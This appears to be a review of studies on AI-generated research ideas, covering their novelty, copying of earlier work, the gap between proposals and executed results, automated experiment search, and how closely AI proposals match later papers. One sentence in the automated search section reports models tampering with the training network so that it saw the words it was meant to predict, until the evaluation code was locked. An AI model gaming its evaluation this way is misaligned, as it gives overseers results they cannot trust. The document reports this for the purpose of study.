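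Si and colleagues accepted this point and planned a harder test. In July 2024 they stored AI ideas on 23 topics, to compare with papers that a leading conference would accept that autumn. Other groups have since compared ideas from newer models with published work, and the published work did much better. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) gave a computer science professor 30 pairs of unlabelled abstracts. Each pair contained a top-rated ICLR paper whose reviewers had praised its originality and an idea from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The professor found the human idea more novel all 30 times. The model had only a single prompt and no access to the literature, so these were not the best ideas it could produce either. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports blind reviews in which AI proposals also scored below papers published in 2026, most of all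 on how likely they seemed to succeed.

Published papers are a demanding benchmark because researchers have had months to drop weak ideas and refine good ones. But a system that set its own agenda would have to do the same work. The 2024 result supports a narrower claim, that a model can match or beat the ideas an expert produces on request in a few hours.

### Prompting is a narrow field

Si and colleagues chose prompting as the topic because they wanted other researchers to carry out the ideas later, and prompting projects need little computing power. They also note that some prompting methods have greatly improved what language models can do. They expect their procedure to work in other fields but say the results might differ.

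In the largest survey outside computing, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences to rate hypotheses that language models had written about the problems in the scientists' own papers. They received usable ratings from 5,259 scientists. The AI hypotheses scored lowest in the social sciences, which suggests that ratings depend on the field. However, the scientists knew that AI had written the hypotheses and did not rate human ones alongside them, so the survey doesn't show whether experts judge AI ideas to be more novel than human ones.

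### How far did the reviewers agree?

To measure agreement, Si and colleagues randomly split each idea's reviewers into two halves. They used one half's scores to identify the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, then checked whether the other half's scores sorted those ideas into high and low the same way. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time. On similar measures, agreement was 66% for the two NeurIPS committees of 2021 and 71.9% for the ICLR submissions, where reviewers could see results as well as plans.

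*Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also found low agreement. It collected more than 6,000 blind comparisons of AI ideas, made by 105 computer science researchers. When two or more researchers judged the same pair, they agreed about novelty 54.4% of the time, with ties counted as half a vote for each side.

Such disagreement between reviewers does not account for the difference in averages. Random noise makes a real difference harder to detect, and the reviewers did not know which ideas came from the model. But the disagreement does make any single rating unreliable. If a laboratory had two reviewers score ten AI ideas and funded the one with the highest score, its choice would depend heavily on luck.

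### Old methods under new names

A bias shared by all the reviewers is a more serious problem than noise, because averaging can't remove it. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) suspected that reviewers were giving credit for unfamiliar wording. They asked 13 experts to assume that AI-written documents contained copied ideas and to look for the sources. The 50 documents were 36 new proposals generated with code released by Si and colleagues, the four AI proposals that Si's group had published as examples, and ten papers by The AI Scientist.

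The experts scored each document from 1 (original) to 5 (the method matches one or two earlier papers step by step). A score of 4 meant that a significant part of the method came from two or three earlier papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi wrote to the source papers' authors to confirm the high scores. Twelve documents, or 24%, had a confirmed score of 4 or 5. The share rises to 36% if it includes high scores that could not be confirmed because the source authors could not be reached.

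Two of the four published examples were among the confirmed cases. One proposed to measure a model's uncertainty by building a "resonance graph" from several of its answers. The method matched one in a 2023 paper step by step, and that paper's authors confirmed the match. The paper used the ordinary term, a weighted adjacency matrix (a table of how similar each answer is to every other). Reviewers in the 2024 study had given this proposal an average overall score of 6, well above the average for proposals from either people or the system.

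Reuse of earlier work could be enough to remove the AI ideas' lead in novelty. Of the 40 documents from Si's system, nine (about 22%) were confirmed cases. Suppose the same share of the AI ideas in the 2024 study reused earlier work, and that reviewers who recognised this would have lowered those ideas' novelty scores from the average of 5.64 to 2. The AI average would then fall to about 4.8, level with the human ideas.

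That calculation assumes that none of the human proposals reused earlier work, and nobody has checked. Gupta and Pruthi gave their experts no human proposals, so we don't know how often those would overlap with earlier work. Telling the experts to expect copying may also have led them to see too much of it. The source authors lowered four scores by two points or more, but the 24% already accounts for this. The study shows that expert reviewers can miss a close copy when they aren't looking for one, but it doesn't show that models copy more than people do.

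The system's own check for copies had removed only about 1% of its proposals. To see why, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. The hard part was finding the source among millions of papers. A model identified the copy about 89% of the time when it was given the source, but the rate dropped to 51% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 69% for GPT-4o when they first had to find the source through Semantic Scholar.

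Newer novelty checks have improved how ideas are compared with earlier work more than how that work is found. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, split each proposal into separate claims and compare each claim with earlier work. Their method caught 97% of disguised papers and wrongly rejected 1.5% of ideas that researchers later pursued. In the test for copies, however, the method had to consider at most 20 papers, and the source was always among them. Liu and colleagues also found that older checks that caught more copies tended to reject more good ideas.

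### Do novel-sounding ideas come true?

Another way to test a novelty rating is to wait and see whether researchers publish similar ideas. *HINDSIGHT* (Jiang, 2026) simulated the wait using past papers. A language model, Llama 3.3, wrote 200 ideas on ten AI topics. For half of them, it could search papers published before June 2023. For the other half, it had only the name of the topic. Jiang then compared the ideas with 27,589 papers from the 30 months starting in June 2023. An idea scored zero if no paper was similar enough. Otherwise it received the score of its best match, based on citations (60%) and acceptance at a top conference (40%).

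A model judge, Qwen3-32B, also rated the ideas. Among the half written with access to earlier papers, ideas the judge rated as more novel tended to score lower against later research (a rank correlation of −0.29). For the other half, the correlation was −0.14, which could easily be chance. Jiang concludes that language models overvalue ideas that only sound novel. One proposal, for a game-theoretic framework for aligning groups of AI systems, got 8 out of 10 for overall quality but was too broad to match any particular paper.

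The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. At −0.29, it accounts for about 8% of the variation in rank, and some negative relation would appear even with a perfect judge, because an original idea should resemble fewer later papers. The judge is also a 2025 model that may have been trained on many of those later papers, so it may have rated ideas as less novel because researchers had since pursued them. Llama's training data ran to December 2023, six months into the test period. Jiang describes this gap as a safety margin, but Llama could have memorized some of the papers it was supposed to anticipate.

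In the same experiment, 81% of the ideas written with access to earlier papers matched later work, compared with 42% of the others. The judge gave the two groups almost the same overall score, 7.44 and 7.40, and rated the ideas written without that access as more novel. Its scores therefore did not measure whether an idea would match research that people later carried out.

### Where model judges and experts part ways

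Jiang's study had no human raters, so it provides little evidence about the experts of 2024. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) compares human and model judges directly. Its benchmark, RQ-Bench, contains 1,434 research questions reconstructed from 746 recent computer science papers. A model reads the earlier work behind a paper and writes five questions, which judges compare with the paper's own question.

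In 50 of these cases, two experts and two model judges compared the authors' question with the best of GPT-5.5's five questions and decided which was less obvious. The experts did not know which question came from GPT-5.5.

| Judge | Preferred the authors' question | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 82% | 10% |
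| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18% | 52% | 30% |

The experts agreed with each other 60% of the time, but with the model judges only 22% to 40% of the time. They said that many of GPT-5.5's questions were small changes to one of the background papers, phrased as gaps in the literature. When Sinhahajari and colleagues asked the model judges which question was tied more closely to its sources, the judges picked GPT-5.5's in at least 82% of cases. So the judges could detect this closeness but did not count it against novelty. A revised prompt made Gemini's questions broader, and the Gemini judge then rated them less original.

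The study was small, with two experts and 50 cases, and the human questions had an advantage because they came from well-cited papers and were worked out by a model with access to the finished paper. But other work finds the same split. In the survey by Bao and colleagues, no model judge's ratings correlated with the scientists' above 0.35. The judges also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own, by 7.30 to 6.20 in one case and 6.67 to 4.36 in another. Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, found that models give much the same reasons as experts but arrive at different scores, so a model's score may be unreliable even when its explanation is sensible.

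A language model's judgment of novelty can change with the wording of the prompt. Sternlicht and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 which of two ideas was novel, with and without a sentence in the prompt saying that conference reviewers had found one novel and the other not. Removing the sentence changed the answer for 55.8% of the pairs. In systems that filter their own ideas, such as The AI Scientist and Co-Scientist, a programmer's small choice of wording could therefore decide which questions get studied.

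Experts' ratings are noisy, but they do reflect a shared standard for what looks new on paper. Bao and colleagues trained a small model on scientists' ratings, and it predicted which of two biology hypotheses a scientist would find more novel 69% of the time. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether ideas were good by having researchers carry them out. The human ideas then scored higher than the language models' ideas on many measures.

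## Do the ideas hold up when someone carries them out?

Si and colleagues paid researchers to turn 43 proposals from their 2024 comparison of human and language-model ideas into finished projects. The model's ideas lost much of their appeal once they were carried out, while the human ideas kept most of theirs. It is less certain that the human ideas were better in the end. In later experiments, software tested hundreds of model-generated ideas against a numerical target. Most of them failed, but some produced real improvements.

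### Forty-three finished projects

Si and colleagues recruited 66 researchers, and 43 finished. Of those, 19 carried out a human's idea and 24 carried out one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each researcher listed preferred topics and was randomly assigned an idea on one of them, so nobody could choose the most promising idea. The researchers weren't told whether their idea came from a human or the model. They had three months and worked an average of about 103 hours, for $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus. Each submitted code and a paper of at least four pages. Then 58 experts, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews, four or five for each project.

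The researchers could change the details of an experiment but not the proposed method. They could switch datasets, metrics or models, write the exact prompts, or add baselines (existing methods that a new one has to beat). They had to list every change, and the team checked the lists. One participant found an idea so vague that carrying it out would have meant inventing the method, and the team dropped that project.

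Some of the changes were unavoidable. One of the model's proposals required a dataset that does not exist. Another needed social information about speakers that its two chosen datasets lacked.

### How far the scores fell

The ideation-execution gap measures how an idea's score changed:

gap = score after execution − score before execution

The model's ideas averaged 6.00 for effectiveness (how well a method works compared with existing ones) as proposals and 4.13 as finished projects, a drop of 1.88 when calculated from unrounded averages. The human ideas dropped 0.05, from 4.83 to 4.78, so the model's ideas fell 1.83 points further. On the review form for finished projects, 6 means noticeable improvements on some datasets, 5 means mixed results, and 3 means the method mostly performs about as well as existing methods.

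| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before → after | Gap | Model's ideas, before → after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 → 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 → 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 → 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 → 3.41 | −1.98 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly further on all four measures, even after a correction for testing several measures at once. Neither group produced strong papers, though. On the overall scale, 4 means rejection at a major AI conference and 6 is just above the acceptance threshold.

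### Did the human ideas end up better?

The human ideas scored higher on every measure in the table. When each of the 181 reviews was treated as a separate data point, their lead was statistically significant for excitement, effectiveness, overall quality and soundness (whether the experiments were technically correct and well designed), but not for novelty. When each idea's scores were averaged into one data point, however, none of the differences was significant, and the smallest p-value was 0.175.

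Counting by idea is safer because reviews of the same project are not independent. If one human idea led to an excellent project, five reviewers might praise it, and in a count by review their praise would count as five pieces of evidence about human ideas in general. The comparison by review also tested only for a human lead, which halves the p-value. Halving 0.175 the same way would still give about 0.09. Si and colleagues accept that they had too few projects to confirm their prediction that the two groups would differ after execution.

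The evidence that the model's ideas fell further in score is better, because that analysis compares each idea with its own earlier score. This removes most of the effect of differences in quality between ideas.

The size of the extra fall is less certain, because the 24 model ideas that researchers carried out had started with unusually high scores. They had averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with 5.47 for all the ideas the system had ranked highest in 2024 and 5.55 for those that Si had picked by hand. The 19 human ideas had averaged 4.83, compared with 5.13 for all 49. Review scores are noisy, so unusually high or low ones tend to move back toward the average on a second reading, even if nobody runs an experiment.

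A rough correction for the lucky start could reduce the difference in effectiveness from 1.83 points to 1.0. If the model's ideas and the human ideas had started from the 2024 averages of 5.47 and 5.13, they would have lost about 1.35 and 0.35 points, respectively. This is close to the largest correction that the lucky start could justify, since some of the 24 ideas may really have been better than average. For novelty, the same correction changes the difference only from 1.04 to 0.97.

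### Why the model's ideas fell further

Changes to the experiments explain little of the difference. Researchers made an average of 3.1 changes to each of the model's ideas and 2.9 to each human idea. Most of the changes improved the experiment, for example by adding a stronger baseline or a newer model.

One kind of change did make some projects weaker. Six of the model's proposals included an evaluation by people, such as native speakers or cultural experts, and the researchers replaced it with automatic scoring to save time and money. A reviewer of one proposal had thought the analysis with native speakers could be a major contribution, and a reviewer of the finished project complained that without human judgments it was hard to tell whether the method worked. But when Si and colleagues left out all six projects, the effectiveness score for the model's remaining ideas fell by 1.92 points,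 slightly more than the 1.88-point drop with those projects included.

The two stages also had different reviewers, but a stricter second panel would have lowered the scores of both groups, and the human ideas stayed within 0.1 points of their earlier scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness. Their overall score fell by 0.63 points, which may reflect a higher standard for finished papers. The overall score of the model's ideas fell by 1.35 points more.

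There is also little sign that the model's ideas got worse treatment. Reviewers found the two groups of projects about equally faithful to the original proposals (6.42 and 6.48 out of 10) and gave their code the same average score. The people who carried out the model's ideas knew their topics slightly better and had typically published more papers than those who carried out the human ideas, but they spent less time on the work (94 hours on average, compared with 113).

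The most likely explanation is that the results exposed flaws that reviewers could not see in the proposals. A reviewer of one proposal wrote, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". The reviews of almost every completed project discussed its results. A method for more empathetic replies was hardly better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. Reviewers of the completed projects also criticised missing baselines, unsuitable metrics and high computing costs, which reviewers of the proposals had rarely mentioned.

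This explanation is incomplete, because reviewers could not see the results of the human proposals either, yet they judged those about right on average and overrated the model's. The human proposals had stayed closer to existing work, which may have made their results easier to predict. The model may also have been better at writing a convincing proposal than at finding a method that works. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) reports a blind test that gives this second possibility some support. Each of its 26 pairs contained the version of an idea that researchers had carried out and an untested rewrite. A judge who saw only the text preferred the untested version in ten pairs.

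The fall in novelty is harder to explain, since running an experiment doesn't make a method less original. Reviewers may have recognised a familiar technique once they could see it in code, without the proposal's unusual vocabulary. Or disappointing results may have led them to score everything else lower. Drops in novelty score correlated with drops in overall score (0.81), which fits either explanation.

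### Proposal scores did not predict success

Ideas' scores as proposals barely predicted which would do well. The correlation between an idea's overall score before and after execution was −0.09 for the model's ideas and 0.16 for the human ones. For excitement, the correlation for the model's ideas was −0.32, so proposals rated more exciting tended to become projects rated less exciting, but with only 24 ideas, this could easily be chance. Noise in both sets of reviews also weakens any correlation.

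This is a problem for any AI scientist system that ranks ideas before testing them. If experts who read a proposal can't tell whether it will work, a model judge trained to agree with them won't either. A judge trained on the results of past experiments might do better. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), AI is in some situations already better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will succeed.

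### One model, one field and one attempt

All the AI-generated ideas came from a single system built on a 2024 model, and all were about prompting. The results might differ for research that involves collecting data or training large models. Only one person carried out each idea, so an unusually good or bad researcher could determine how well it did. As in the 2024 comparison, most of the human ideas were not their authors' best.

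The rule against changing the method kept the comparison fair but made the projects unlike ordinary research. Li and Chen point out that researchers revise their ideas as results come in, so the idea in a published paper is rarely the one the project started with. The study therefore tested first drafts of ideas, and could not show whether a model would improve its ideas after seeing the results.

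### Letting software test the ideas

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models that chance by replacing the human researchers with software that turns a written idea into code, runs the experiment and returns the result. A language model first writes ten versions of the code changes in parallel, correcting each up to twice. The software takes the first version that fits the existing program and sends the experiment to a cluster of graphics processors.

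They set the models two problems, each with working code to improve:

- In the mathematics task, the aim was to train a small language model to solve more problems correctly within a fixed time. The starting code used GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning in which the model tries each problem several times and learns from the attempts that beat the group's average.
- In the speed task, the aim was to train a small language model from scratch to a set level of accuracy in predicting text, as quickly as possible. The task comes from a public contest called the nanoGPT speedrun.

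A search began with 50 new ideas for the mathematics task or 80 for the speed task. In each later round, the model saw earlier ideas with their results. It wrote some of its new ideas by combining earlier ones that had beaten the starting code, and for the rest it had to propose something completely different. The split was even at first and then shifted towards combining successes. After ten rounds, the best results were:

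| Task | Starting code | Best result from search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (problems solved) | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Speed (training time) | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

In mathematics, the search scored 0.6 points higher than the best student in a Stanford graduate course that had set the same task. That lead is too small to mean much, since the search's score was the highest of several hundred attempts measured on the same set of problems. In the speed task, the best human contest entry by December 2025 trained the model more than nine times as fast as the search's solution did.

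Over the first three rounds of the speed task, GPT-5 found better solutions with feedback than when it wrote the same number of ideas without any. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 soon stopped improving, and only Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better solutions. Careful tuning also contributed a lot to the best mathematics result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found that a simpler training rule worked better than the standard one, then adjusted the settings around that rule.

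An idea could also fail because of the code. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 implemented its own ideas for the mathematics task, 84% of them ran, compared with only 42% when GPT-5 wrote the code for the same ideas. Some of the ideas that scored nothing may therefore have been good ones that the coding model failed to implement.

### Why reinforcement learning favoured simple ideas

Si and colleagues also tried to train an open model, Qwen3-30B, to generate better ideas, using reinforcement learning with the result of each experiment as the reward. The average result improved, but the best result in each round did not. On the mathematics task, the average rose from 25.3% to 34.3% over 40 rounds of training, with failed experiments counted as zero.

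The model had learned to propose low-risk ideas. In the speed task, two simple changes made up 51 of the 128 ideas in the first round and 119 of the 128 by round 68. One replaced a standard component of the network with a similar one, and the other averaged several saved copies of the network.

This happens because training rewards the average score, and code that fails to run scores zero. Suppose an ambitious idea would score 60% but its code runs only 40% of the time, while a simple idea would score 48% and its code runs 95% of the time. The ambitious idea averages 24% and the simple one about 46%, so training favours the simple idea. But a researcher looking for a discovery would prefer the ambitious idea, because failed attempts use up only computing time and one success is enough.

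Si and colleagues tried rewarding longer reasoning, penalising repetition and showing the model earlier results, but saw no clear gain. In a later study, *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), a different form of reinforcement learning led to fewer prediction errors than the ordinary form on a similar speedrun task, given the same time. This improved the score, but it does not show that the model kept a wide range of ideas.

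### Why a measurable target makes this a different test

The search's success is consistent with the execution study, because the search needed only one good idea out of hundreds, while the execution study tried each idea once and counted every result towards the average. On both of the search's tasks and for all three models, ideas that changed the algorithm did worse on average than the code they were supposed to improve.

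A search can discard its failures only if something identifies them reliably and with little effort. Here a single score did that. The team locked the evaluation code after models in early trials repeatedly changed the network in a way that let it see the words it was supposed to predict, which would have made the score meaningless. Much research has no such score. The reviewers in the execution study had to judge whether a finding was original, whether the experiments supported it and whether it mattered.

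People had set most of the agenda before the search began, since they chose both problems, the starting code, the score and the time limits. Within those limits, the models could try anything. Si and colleagues did not test whether the winning ideas would work on larger models or other data, or assess whether the ideas were new.

### What 2026 models have been tested on

Nobody seems to have repeated the execution study with newer models, so it is unknown whether a 2026 model's ideas would fall as far when carried out. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, warn that a limitation measured on one model is evidence only about that model on that date. They add that, since 2019, later models have overcome such limitations within months.

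On measurable targets, newer models have done much better. *Aster* (2026) describes an AI system that improved the speedrun record itself, from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds, although it started from the best existing program and gained only 1.6%. Another version of the contest counts training steps instead of time. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that, after about 10,000 experiments, agents needed 2,930 steps in May, compared with 2,990 for the human record.

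People had cut the record to 2,600 steps by August. That month, Prime Intellect tested 18 models without internet access. Its *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports that the best, Claude Fable 5, got from 3,290 steps to 2,726, or 82% of the way to the human record. None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. The main difference between strong and weak models was how well they tested their ideas. Weaker models often gave up on an idea after one bad result, and one twice abandoned a useful technique because of bugs in its own code. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments and retried ideas that had failed under earlier conditions.

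*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the closest comparison with human ideas. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train small language models out of ten faults, such as deception and flattery. For seven of the faults, 28 experienced researchers contributed 30 ideas, spending up to eight hours on each. The team carried out these ideas and scored them with the same tests. The agents' best methods scored higher, and on average the agents overtook the best human ideas after six hours.

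Gains on a chosen score may not last outside the test. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it. But according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gains vanished in production. The methods Chen and colleagues tested have held up better so far. For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to larger models.

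Chen and colleagues say their comparison between the agents and human researchers is not direct, because the agents tried between 44 and 221 methods for each fault and learned from every result, while the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results and could not revise them. A real replication of the execution study would give experts and a current model the same number of attempts, and reviewers would judge the finished work without knowing whose idea it was.

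## Do AI systems choose the same research directions as human researchers?

So far, AI systems mostly do not choose the same research directions as human researchers. Language models' proposals resemble the papers researchers later publish much less than those papers resemble one another. The proposals also cluster around fewer kinds of idea. Neither pattern is visible when experts rate ideas one at a time or when someone carries out a single idea, so several groups have compared thousands of ideas at once.

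### Good ideas that are all alike

Suppose an AI system writes a thousand proposals about sleep and memory, and all of them combine two existing theories. A reviewer who reads three may find them sensible and new, but only someone who looks at the whole set would notice that none involves questioning an old assumption or building a better instrument. This would matter little to a laboratory that needs one idea, but a field that took most of its ideas from this system would neglect other kinds of research.

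Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, found a milder version of this pattern. For each of 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences, a language model identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired it. Nine models each read the titles and abstracts of those works and wrote a new idea. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, also sorted all the human and AI ideas into seven categories of motivation and seven of method.

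| | Published papers | Nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation is to connect separate lines of work | 12.1% | 47.1% to 64.2% |
| Method is to combine or unify existing approaches | 5.1% | 22.5% to 38.7% |
| Spread of motivations | 0.926 | 0.550 to 0.758 |
| Spread of methods | 0.920 | 0.723 to 0.879 |

Spread is a normalised entropy. It equals 0 if all the ideas fall into one category and 1 if they divide evenly among all seven.

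A model judge rated Claude Sonnet 4.6's individual ideas slightly higher than the human ones for how precisely they identified an obstacle (2.60 against 2.56 out of 3), but nearly half or more of Claude's ideas still proposed connecting separate lines of work. When Chen and colleagues reduced each idea to one sentence, "integrate" was the main verb in 34% of the sentences from two of the models, compared with 2% of the human ones. Human researchers more often proposed to "replace" a specific part of an existing method (9%, against 1% for the models).

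Longer reasoning made the ideas more alike. It raised the share of connecting ideas from 50% to 71% for Qwen3-8B and from 52% to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Using summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts also moved both models further from the human pattern.

The task may have encouraged the models to connect ideas, because they received a small set of papers and an instruction to look for gaps across them. Rewording the prompt made little difference, but the models still received a set of papers. The researchers who wrote the real papers could also draw on failed experiments, colleagues and long-term plans. The study is good evidence of what models do with a reading list, but weaker evidence of what they would pursue if they chose their own reading.

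### Agents that can look further afield

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, generated 219,655 research ideas with five models and five agent designs, including versions of The AI Scientist and Co-Scientist. The ideas covered 155 research areas in 12 fields, from pancreatic cancer to offshore wind power. Each run began with five related papers, and every design except the simplest could search for more in the literature available at that time.

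| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between ideas in one area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Average distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |
| Citation score | 0.387 | 0.492 |

The distances are between embeddings, so a larger number means less similar text. In the last three rows, the human papers are later papers that cited at least one of the five starting papers.

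All four measures favour the human papers, but they are not equally convincing. The first gap is only 7.5%, and part of it could come from writing style. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) showed that answers to the same prompt often have similar embeddings even when they express different ideas, and argued that claims of sameness need a human baseline. Tang and Yang have one, but they compare texts by thousands of human authors with AI texts from five sets of prompts. The second measure may exaggerate human exploration, because a paper on a distant topic can cite one of the starting papers in passing.

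The citation score is the weakest measure. A new idea has no citations, so Tang and Yang estimated its score by averaging the citation counts of the 20 most similar human papers. When they tested this method on papers with known citation counts, the correlation between estimated and actual counts was only 0.155. GPT-5.4's ideas also scored about the same as the human papers.

Only 10.5% of the AI ideas contained a research question absent from the five starting papers, while 90.4% contained a new method. The agents mostly kept the question they started from and changed how to answer it, even though they were told to be novel. Tang and Yang do not report the same figures for human papers, so it's unclear how unusual this is.

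### Comparing proposals with the next year's papers

IdeaTaste, a benchmark by Zhong and colleagues, tests whether models choose the same research directions as a research community. The team collected the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas: machine-learning systems, code generation, world models (software that predicts how an environment will change) and automated research. Agents running on six language models searched this collection and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the team compared with 11,566 papers published between January and August 2026.

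Citation matching measures whether the proposals build on the same earlier work. It divides the number of sources two documents share by the total number of different sources they cite. Suppose a proposal cites 10 papers, a 2026 paper cites 15, and five appear in both lists. Together they cite 20 different papers, so the overlap is 5 / 20, or 0.25.

The benchmark measures how much each proposal overlaps with its closest 2026 paper and averages the results, then does the same for each 2026 paper and its closest proposal. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two averages, so a narrow group of proposals can't score well. If a thousand proposals all resembled one paper, their average overlap with it might be 0.5, while the average 2026 paper might overlap with its closest proposal by only 0.05. The score would then be 2 × 0.5 × 0.05 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 0.09.

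Idea matching compares the content of the proposals with that of the 2026 papers. A language model summarises every document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. For each 2026 paper, a model judge checks whether any of the five most similar proposals agrees with it under each heading. Agreement counts for more under headings where it is rare. Each heading has a weight of −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the fraction of 2026 papers that agree with another 2026 paper under that heading.

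Among papers on machine-learning systems, 28% shared a problem with another paper, but only 4% shared an approach. Because rarer matches count for more, a matching problem is worth about 1.8 points and a matching approach about 4.6. A matching motivation is worth 1.2 points, a matching plan 3.8, and a matching type of contribution almost none. A proposal with the same problem and motivation as a paper, but a different approach and plan, would cover about 3.0 of 11.5 points, or 27% of that paper.

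Even human papers rarely match one another closely, so Zhong and colleagues compare the 2026 papers with each other to set a human level, which is about 19% for citations and 12% for ideas. The proposals averaged about 5% and 2%, or 26% and 18% of the human level. If two documents each cite 20 papers, a 19% overlap means that they share about six of them, and 5% means about two.

The human level is a demanding standard because some researchers who published in 2026 could read other work from that year, which the agents could not. Most of the six models are also small or inexpensive, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so stronger models might do better. However, newer models did not match more ideas. The two models trained before 2026 reached 26% of the human level on ideas, and the four released in 2026 reached 14%, even though some of those four may have seen the 2026 papers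 in training.

Models did much better on another benchmark. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, had models write five ideas for a topic and checked whether any matched a paper from the next few months. GPT-4.1 produced a match in 49% of cases when it worked from recent abstracts, and in 76% when it first condensed the literature into a paragraph. The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B reached 95% with the second method.

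The two results are compatible because Li and colleagues tested whether at least one idea out of five came true, while idea matching measures how much of a whole community's work the proposals cover. Broad wording also makes a match easier, and in a separate check, the Qwen2.5 models' ideas were broader than GPT-4.1's. Breadth may have helped Llama 4 Scout in IdeaTaste, where it matched the most human ideas but received the lowest ratings from expert reviewers.

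### More context and more proposals

Zhong and colleagues gave the agents four starting points. Some agents received only the definition of their area, and others also received a topic. A third group got a list of the area's most common tasks and methods, with the share of 2025 papers that used each. The last group had a topic and could read proposals that other agents had written. The starting point strongly affected how widely the proposals ranged but hardly affected how well they matched human work. The agents with the list did worst on citation matching in 19 of 24 comparisons.

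*RAP* (2026) tested whether agents could recognise and forecast changes in AI fields' shares of new papers. Searching the literature helped the stronger agents recognise recent changes, but it did little to improve their forecasts and sometimes made them worse.

Generating more proposals increased matching only slightly. The main comparisons used groups of 300 proposals, far fewer than the number of human papers from 2026, so the human papers had more chances to match. The team therefore enlarged the groups for two of the models until there were as many proposals as papers, 3.8 to 17 times the original number. Matching rose slowly and levelled off well below the human level.

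Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness lies more in turning research directions into concrete approaches than in finding the directions a community works on. For example, some language models are made of many "experts", only a few of which are active at a time, and fetching the others is slow on a device with little memory. A 2026 paper retrained the model to keep using the experts it had used recently. One AI proposal for the same problem left the model unchanged and tried to predict from the user's prompt which experts to fetch early.

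In one study of automated research, how closely AI proposals matched human research depended on who chose the topics. Each document was labelled by task and method, and proposals from DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents were compared with human papers from 2026. When the agents were assigned topics and could read each other's work, their proposals missed 5.5% of the task-label uses in the human papers. When they chose their own topics, they missed 49.7%. With that freedom, they used 36 task labels, compared with 200 in the human papers, and repeatedly proposed building benchmarks.

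The gap appears in the choice of problem as well as the approach. Depending on the area and instructions, DeepSeek's proposals shared a problem with about 1% to 3.5% of the 2026 papers, compared with 19% to 28% for other human papers. So the agents could cover a community's broad topics when given those topics, but they rarely arrived at its specific questions.

### Could a different choice be a better one?

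A system can have a low matching score and still choose good research directions. Zhong and colleagues measure what researchers chose, whether or not they chose well, so a weak 2026 paper counts as much as a strong one. A system with a perfect score would propose only what people were about to do anyway. Good ideas that researchers weren't about to pursue could be a system's most useful contribution.

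Eleven experienced reviewers scored 96 AI proposals and 96 papers from 2026 without knowing the source of each document. In each group, 48 documents had a match in the other group and 48 did not. Each document received two reviews, and the team converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 100.

| Average score | AI, matched | Human, matched | AI, unmatched | Human, unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 39.2 | 50.0 | 37.9 | 49.0 |
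| Feasibility | 66.2 | 74.5 | 61.5 | 76.3 |
| Expected success | 54.2 | 69.0 | 46.6 | 72.4 |

The unmatched AI proposals scored lowest on all three measures. Zhong and colleagues take this as a sign that these proposals are weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities.

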